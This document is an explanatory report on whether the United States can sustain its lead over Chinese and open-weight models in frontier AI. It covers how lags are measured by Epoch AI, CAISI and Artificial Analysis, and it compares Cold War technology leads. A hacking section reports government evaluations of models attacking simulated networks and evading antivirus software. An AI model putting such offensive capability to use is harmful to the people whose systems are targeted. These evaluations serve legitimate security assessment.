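# Whether the United States can sustain its lead in frontier AI

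## What does it mean to lead in frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. General-purpose means a single model can write software, answer questions about medicine or law, work through mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. American companies have built almost every model that was the most capable of its day. Chinese companies have followed, lately months behind, and officials in Washington now treat the American lead as a matter of national security.

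The leader in frontier AI is the country or company with the most capable model. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a country leads only as long as its companies keep producing better ones.

### Making a frontier model

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers find good values for these numbers in two main stages of training and then use the model.

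Pretraining comes first. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and code, often with images, and have the model predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it. After every batch of predictions, software measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. Over trillions of fragments, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Tens of thousands of chips may run as one machine for weeks or months, exchanging results so often that the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Fewer people are needed, but they must know how to keep such a run from failing and which mixture of data and settings will work well at full size. They learn this largely from smaller trial runs, which also need chips.

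A pretrained model can continue text plausibly but is still far from doing what a user asks. The next stage of training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers set the model tasks whose results they can score, such as a programming problem with hidden tests. The model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating attempts takes up most of the chips' time. Suitable tasks are often scarce, because people have to devise large numbers of problems that are hard, realistic and difficult to cheat on. A developer can avoid some of this work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

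After training, the developer runs the model for its users, which is called inference. A company pays for a training run once, but every answer costs money, so methods that make answers cheaper are valuable. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, described two such methods that Chinese developers rely on because they are short of chips. A "mixture-of-experts" design activates only some of the model's parameters for each fragment of text. Quantization stores the parameters with less numerical precision, so the model uses less memory and runs faster, though extreme quantization makes its answers worse.

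All of this requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute between serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. In Gan's illustrative baseline, 45 per cent goes to customers, 50 per cent to making models stronger and 5 per cent to safety. Chips used for one purpose are unavailable for the others, so a developer with few chips has to choose more often than one with many between earning money from its present model and building the next. Better methods ease this choice by raising algorithmic efficiency, which means that a given level of ability requires less compute.

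### The developers

After training a model, a developer decides whether to release its parameters, also called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and everyone else can only send the model queries, usually for a fee. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Most of the strongest American models are closed, while many Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

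The five most important American developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT, the models behind ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Associated Press survey in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) highlights three Chinese startups, Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), along with the Chinese technology giant Alibaba (Qwen).

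American companies are ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the ranking that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, and the highest-ranked open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then.

A country can lead in building AI models without leading in using them. Adoption, the use of AI across an economy, a government or armed forces, depends on prices, habits and regulation as well as on the quality of the best model. Chan argued that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level general intelligence than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and that China is in effect running several races at once. If Chan is right, the United States could stay ahead at the frontier for years while China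 gets more out of the technology.

### Three measures of a lead

Newspapers report the gap between American and Chinese models sometimes in points and sometimes in months. These are different quantities, and there is a third that neither measures.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, measured in points on some scale. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today.

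The size of a lead measured in points depends on how the index is built. Artificial Analysis computes its index from a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks. In October it replaced or upgraded several of them and moved 60 per cent of the index to tests with private questions or answers. With that revision, it reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had gone from 3 points to 12. Changing the tests can widen the gap even if no laboratory has gained or lost ground. Leads measured in months are easier to compare, which is one reason analysts prefer them, but they can also mislead.

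In October, Claude Opus 5.5 stood at 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, a capability gap of 12 points. Suppose, for illustration, that both gain two points a month. The leader would have been at 46 six months earlier, so the lag is six months. If the leader halted, the follower would also take six months to catch up, provided it kept gaining two points a month.

That would be true only if the follower could keep up its speed with nobody moving ahead of it. Some of a follower's progress is its own research. The rest is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge and capabilities to rivals, and diffusion slows as the amount left to learn shrinks. Gan's simplest model writes the follower's speed as *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Say that own research supplies 0.4 of the follower's two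 points a month and diffusion the other 1.6, which makes *δ* about 0.13. Once the leader halts, the 0.4 continues and the 1.6 dwindles. After six months the follower has made up a little over eight of the 12 points, and its speed has dropped to about 0.9 points a month. It draws level after 12 months, twice the lag. The general formula is

catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The more a follower depends on diffusion, the further its catch-up time exceeds its lag.

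Gan's own scenario also pairs a six-month lag with a 12-month catch-up. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as inputs to a scenario; nobody has measured them. The share of the follower's progress attributed to diffusion is sensitive to these figures. If catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies a share of 94 per cent, while an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent.

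Catching up can also take less time than the lag. In the fuller version of the model, where compute keeps growing and AI speeds up AI research, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches a halted leader in 4.4 months. A rival that is six months behind may therefore need a year to draw level, or less than five months, and a government can't tell which from the lag alone.

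### The American goal

The US government has changed how large a technological lead it seeks. Sullivan (2022), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, is a speech of 16 September 2022 by President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said the government had for years worked on a "sliding scale" under which the United States had to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He dropped that premise, saying that for technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", "we must maintain as large of ..."

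The sentence was about chips, but elsewhere in the speech Sullivan listed AI among the computing technologies in which American leadership was a "national security imperative". The following month, the Biden administration introduced export controls (government rules that restrict sales abroad) on advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Because frontier models run on advanced chips, chip policy was from then on also, in practice, AI policy.

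Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July, with an epigraph in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its introduction compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan also calls for American leadership in applying AI, so it treats leading as more than having the best model. It identifies slow adoption in large organisations, more than any shortage of models, as the present bottleneck.

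The aim has not changed since then. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still describes a race for global dominance, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 made it policy to protect American technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the summary in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The vocabulary has changed, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that a September order told federal agencies to use that term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. In newer federal documents, "super intelligence" therefore means AI of any kind, including modest systems.

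According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Washington wants to lead in frontier AI because it believes whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years.

### First place, a wider margin and sole possession

"A couple of generations ahead", "as large of a lead as possible" and "unchallenged" are different goals. Debate about the American lead tends to conflate three questions that can have different answers.

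One, the least demanding, is whether the United States can stay first by any margin, however thin. In the arithmetic above, the leader could slow from two points a month to 0.4, the speed of the follower's own research, and the follower would keep getting closer but never overtake it.

Whether the United States can widen its lead depends on how the lead is measured. If the leader permanently speeds up from two points a month to three, then under Gan's equations the gap grows from 12 points and settles at 19.5. The wider gap gives the follower more to learn from, so it speeds up until it too is gaining three points a month. As a result, the lag barely changes, settling at six and a half months, while catch-up time rises from 12 months to about 15. These speeds are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them, so a claim that the lead has or has not widened means little without a stated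 measure.

Ranking first does not guarantee that the United States can keep a capability to itself for long. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and DW reported that it equalled or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some tests, with far less computing power. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month, behind Fable 5 and an OpenAI model. By the middle of September it had fallen to ninth, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. American companies led at both dates, but by late July Moonshot had much of the capability that had put them ahead in early summer, and it was about to let anyone download its model.

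Whether a government needs to be first or to be the only one with a capability depends on what it wants the lead for. If the aim is for American companies to sell the best product and have the most say over technical standards, being first by even a few weeks may well be enough. If the aim is a military or intelligence advantage that works only while the other side lacks the same tool, the government needs sole possession for long enough to build the tool into an operation and use it.

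## How far behind are China and the open-weight models?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Testers largely agree about how good the models are, but differ over which tests to use and how close a trailing model must come to count as caught up.

Analysts track how far China trails the United States and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In practice these two gaps are almost the same because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. Exceptions include Qwen3-Max, whose weights Alibaba kept private, and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published.

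### From test scores to months

To compute a lag, analysts need a scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark won't do, because early models score near zero on a hard test and recent ones near 100 per cent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

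score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.

Software then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If several models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so the software can compare models that never took the same test. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, so only differences between them are meaningful. Epoch's published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025,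 at 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's abilities. In their data, several Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images. An overall lag is therefore an average, and a follower may be closer or further behind on particular abilities.

Epoch uses the scale to calculate China's lag on a given day. It takes the best Chinese model on that day, finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, and counts the time between. It treats scores within one point as equal. Across all days from 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag came at the start, when no Chinese model matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. American companies built every frontier model in the period.

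Under the same rule, the scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 extend the record. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points. OpenAI had passed that score in December, so the lag was seven months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. OpenAI had passed that score only on 5 March, so the lag fell to a little over four months. No Chinese developer had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, so the lag had grown back to almost six months.

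The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops all at once. It is therefore shortest on launch day and longest the day before, so an average over many days is a safer guide than a measurement on either.

### The government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

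CAISI's formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had answered different exam questions. It works with single tasks where Epoch works with whole benchmarks, and it is simpler:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty).

The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, are then e^(ability − difficulty). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescales ability so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

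DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). CAISI gives an error of 28 points either way for each score. If those errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

How large this gap looks depends on the task. Where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 10 per cent of the time, 14 times the odds would give GPT-5.5 about 61 per cent. Where it succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 93 per cent. Where it succeeds 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach only 99.8 per cent. The difference is small there because the test is saturated, meaning that the best models already get almost everything right. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so anyone who compares the two models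 mainly on school mathematics competitions will conclude that they are practically equal. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

DeepSeek's own technical report gave a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks it listed, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. It did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Besides PortBench, these included a set of hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated its score at 32 per cent against 71 for GPT-5.5, and ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles, where it scored 46 per cent against 79. PortBench is private and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are nearly private, so it is hard for developers to prepare for them.

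The previous autumn, CAISI had found similar unevenness in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat GPT-5 by 93 per cent to 92 on one mathematics competition but lost to it by 40 to 74 on a set of hacking tasks. Epoch AI also reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks. Distillation from American models might produce the same unevenness.

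### Can CAISI's figure be trusted?

The choice of tests increased DeepSeek's lag from two months to eight, so an obvious objection is that CAISI, an American government agency, chose tests on which American models do well. CAISI says it committed to the suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. That addresses cherry-picking but doesn't make the suite neutral. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and it tested V4 Pro's abstract reasoning on only one benchmark. Outsiders also can't check PortBench because it is private.

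CAISI could also have run DeepSeek's V4 Pro badly. It hosted the model on rented servers and used the same general-purpose agent software for every model, which may not get the best performance from each. But it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Epoch's index, which is produced outside the government, offers better support for the eight-month figure. It uses a different collection of results and a somewhat different formula, and it places DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. CAISI put the model in almost exactly the same place, so the figure does not depend on CAISI's private tests.

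CAISI's next large evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. Z.ai itself had placed GLM-5.2 at coding between Claude Opus 4.7, released two months before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8, released three weeks before it.

| Estimate of the lag at release | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
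|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | about 2 months | under 1 month to 2 months (coding) |
| CAISI | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, with its one-point rule | 6½ months | 7 months |

CAISI's two figures are weak evidence that China gained two months on the United States in the spring. The July suite had no tests of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's worst areas, and GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch's scores point slightly the other way.

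The lag estimates are also sensitive to small differences in score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.05 points less than GPT-5 Pro, just outside the one-point tolerance. If it had scored a tenth of a point more, the two would have counted as equal and the lag would have been five months instead of six and a half. Measurement error could therefore easily produce a change of a month or two in the lag from one model to the next.

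### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, and these figures are lower. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of about three months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly one to five months, and an average gap of seven points on the ECI. In its update for 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months and the gap was eight points.

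These numbers look inconsistent. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the leader needs nearly seven months to gain eight points, but Epoch reports four months.

The estimated lag depends mostly on what Epoch counts as catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time using a new random sample of its benchmark results. It treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. An open model can therefore count as level even if it is probably still worse. Epoch says the lag would be six months if it required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

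That leaves a difference of about one month, which is within the margin of error. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the gap is seven to 11 points, or six to nine months at the average pace. The frontier also advances in jumps when companies release models, and dividing by a yearly average smooths out those jumps.

Both rules are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. The four-month figure marks the point at which an open model may plausibly have caught up, so it is more useful to a bank that wants to know how soon criminals might have today's best hacking model. A government that wants to know how long its companies have probably been ahead would find the six-month figure more useful. The looser rule also explains much of the difference between the open-model lag and the seven-month lag that Epoch found between the United States and China using a tolerance of only one point.

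The gap between open and closed models has varied a good deal around its average. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index. It reopened that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 brought open models closer to the state of the art than at any time since Llama 3, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

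### Gaps in per cent

Newspapers often quote the American lead as a percentage. Stanford has put it at 2.7 per cent, and Bloomberg Intelligence at 6 per cent and later at about 3. A percentage means very little on many leaderboards, though figures like these make the lead sound negligible.

The percentage difference between two scores on Epoch's index depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and Claude Fable 5, the best American model on the index when Kimi K3 came out, scored 162.5, a difference of 3 per cent. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150, they would have scored 57.3 and 62.5, a difference of 8 per cent, but the lag would still be a little over four months. Leaderboards that rank models by users' votes have the same problem if they use Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, because those have no natural zero either.

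The Artificial Analysis index has a different weakness. Its scores can't be compared across versions because the tests change, and October's change was only the latest. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 had already replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54. By October, its much stronger successor, Kimi K3, had only 44 because the index had become harder.

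### Hacking

Testers have studied hacking more closely than any other ability, because governments want to know when dangerous skills will reach people whom no company can monitor. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

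The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack alone. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning as easily as through a lack of hacking knowledge.

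CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. Two governments therefore independently found a lag of about four months in hacking, two months shorter than the overall lag CAISI found for the model.

Kimi K3 seemed at first to be much further behind. In July the two institutes tested it together on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models averaged 20. When partial progress was also counted, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent against an American average of 76.2, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi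 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The comparison of zero with 20 somewhat overstates the gap, because a model that reliably completes the first few steps of this kind of attack but never the last scores the same as one that can't begin. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and warned that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone.

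Chinese models can also be much cheaper to use, which a lag in ability does not measure. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and put the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. But not all Chinese models are this cheap. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the end of 2026

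Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from Kimi K3's 44 and three points below Claude Opus 5.5.

That near-tie lasted only days. After Artificial Analysis revised its tests on 27 October, the two models stood at 46 and 58. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 in November, which widened the gap to 19 points. Comparing 65 with the trailing model's score from before the revision would wrongly give a gap of ten. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave the gap as 11 to 12 points, which fits the leading models of October but leaves out Fable 5.2.

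The same article has the shortest lag reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed American model within 93 days on a separate measure called the Progress Index. This is one model on one new index, so it deserves less weight than Epoch's averages.

Moonshot's extra training improved some abilities much more than others. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compiles the independent results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model carries out programming jobs on a computer, Kimi K3 scored 13 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the score rose only from 47 to 52, compared with 61 for Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 at operating business software, by 73 per cent to 70, but lost to it on research-level physics, by 32 to 25. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 38 per cent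 on scientific computing tasks, against 63 for Opus 5.5 and 68 for GPT-6 Astra. So in October China was roughly level with a leading American model at some kinds of office and programming work but clearly behind it in science.

The newest estimate of the lag in months also comes from hacking tests. In July, UK AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April, but by December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was between four and five months behind when it launched and about five months behind when Moonshot published the weights. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*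 (2026), Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of the new networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts. Neither model got through the hardest network. UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, but the leading models are improving quickly, so the models anyone can download are too. In early July, the best open-weight model typically stalled a third of the way through a network with no active defences. Five months later, the best open-weight model could sometimes get past real-time antivirus software and patched machines.

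## How long did American technological leads last in the Cold War?

When the United States was first with a major weapon or military system during the Cold War, the Soviet Union usually matched it within five years. Chinese AI models now trail American ones by months. The American leads in computers and stealth aircraft lasted much longer. Soviet computers were still years behind in the mid-1980s, and no rival put a stealth aircraft into service until more than three decades after the United States did.

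Each row below compares the two sides at the same milestone.

| Technology | Milestone | United States | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | US, 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb | First test | November 1952 | August 1953 | US, 9 months (3 years on a stricter definition) |
| Nuclear submarine | First voyage on nuclear power | January 1955 | July 1958 | US, 3½ years |
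| Intercontinental missile | First successful long-range test | November 1958 | August 1957 | USSR, 15 months |
| Satellite | First in orbit | January 1958 | October 1957 (Sputnik) | USSR, 4 months |
| Photographic satellite | First film returned from orbit | August 1960 | April 1962 | US, 1 year 8 months |
| Human spaceflight | First person in orbit | February 1962 | April 1961 | USSR, 10 months |
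| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | First deployment | June 1970 | 1974–75 | US, 4½ to 5 years |
| Satellite navigation (GPS and the Soviet GLONASS) | First satellite launched | February 1978 | October 1982 | US, 4 years 8 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft | Entry into service | October 1983 | 2017 (China) | US, about 34 years |

The median American lead here is a little over four years. The three Soviet leads were shorter, and they are closer to one lead than three because the missile, Sputnik and the first cosmonaut's flight all relied on versions of the same rocket, the R-7. The R-7 was a clumsy weapon, and the Soviet Union never deployed more than a handful.

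Some of these intervals depend heavily on the choice of milestone. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a US Air Force thesis, reports that the Soviet Union took nine months to imitate the American hydrogen bomb, but the two devices were very different. The American device, tested in 1952, was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, put its yield at 10.4 megatons. The Soviet device was small enough for a bomber but had about a twenty-fifth of the yield, most of it from ordinary fission. Soviet scientists first tested a bomb of the American two-stage type in November 1955, three years after the Americans. They had also started work on hydrogen weapons long before the 1952 test, so the nine-month gap does not measure how long they took to copy the American bomb.

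The length of the American lead in satellite navigation also depends on which systems and milestones are compared. GLONASS began almost five years after GPS, yet Russia completed its set of 24 satellites within about a year of the United States declaring GPS fully operational. An older American system, Transit, led its Soviet counterpart by more than seven years.

The list includes only technologies that worked, so anyone who relies on it alone will overestimate how reliably money and talent produce a lead. It leaves out failures such as Nike-X, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles. In 1966 the secretary of the army, Stanley Resor, said that engineers had solved every major problem of Nike-X, but its descendant opened at a single site in 1975 and closed within months, as *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts.

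### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. By then the Soviet leadership knew a good deal about the American project from its spies but had not made building its own bomb a priority. A KGB officer quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) explained that Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste enormous sums.

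The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to set up a special committee under Beria two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, hundreds of thousands of people, including builders, were working at the project's sites by the late 1940s. The government told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, not to worry about cost, even though the war had wrecked the country. Brow uses an index of national power that combines steel, energy, population and military strength. On this index, the Soviet Union had about 12 per cent of the world total in 1946, compared with 38 per cent for the United States at the end of the war.

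Espionage helped the Soviets build their first atomic bomb. By January 1945 the Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. The most important was the physicist Klaus Fuchs. According to The New York Review of Books, his information let Kurchatov follow the route the Americans had already taken. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

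The Soviet physicist Flerov, who had worked under Kurchatov, told an interviewer in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years at most. Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. Flerov had a reason to play down the spies, since he shared the credit for the bomb. But scientists at Los Alamos had taken a similar view in September 1945, saying that other countries could probably build a bomb within a few years because physicists everywhere already knew the underlying principles. If Flerov was right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six at most.

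American officials expected the atomic monopoly to last far longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it would last at least 20 years. As late as 1948, he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to repeat the American achievement.

The CIA's analysts were closer than Groves, but their forecast became less accurate over time. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible one. The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

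*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's mistake largely to uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on rich ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet plants often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments had also restricted sales of processing equipment, and the analysts assumed the restrictions were working.

There was good evidence against this view. Around the start of 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

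The analysts wrote in June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they set this evidence aside because pre-war geological surveys showed too little Soviet uranium to supply such reactors, and they concluded that the Soviet Union could be running no more than a very small pilot reactor. Soviet miners were already digging ore in the Urals that the surveys had missed. Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as a timetable. The Americans had had to find out whether a bomb would work, but everyone knew that it would by the time Stalin gave his order.

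The United States might have missed the end of its nuclear monopoly if the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a year earlier. The American network for detecting nuclear tests was not working routinely until the spring of 1949, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. An American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test in early September of that year.

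In the next decade Americans overestimated the Soviet Union instead. Norris and colleagues describe how inflated estimates of the Soviet bomber force led the United States to build some 7,000 nuclear warheads for air defence. The Soviet Union actually had about 160 long-range bombers.

The United States also had very few bombs for most of the four years of its monopoly. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, including 235 for 1949, but the department's are official, and its figure for 1947 matches the one Norris and colleagues give. Nuclear material and parts such as the explosive castings that set off the bomb were scarce. The standard model of 1947 was also too heavy and took a long time to assemble. The Mark 4, the first bomb that American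 factories mass-produced, went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test ended the monopoly.

Brow nonetheless credits the monopoly with letting the United States send soldiers home while the Soviet army stayed large, and with giving President Truman the confidence to stand firm when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Some American officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by bombing any country that tried to build a weapon, but Truman's government rejected the idea.

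### Copying IBM

According to the CIA, Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet industry then fell behind in both volume and quality. By the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. Users often modified their computers, so even two of the same model might be incompatible.

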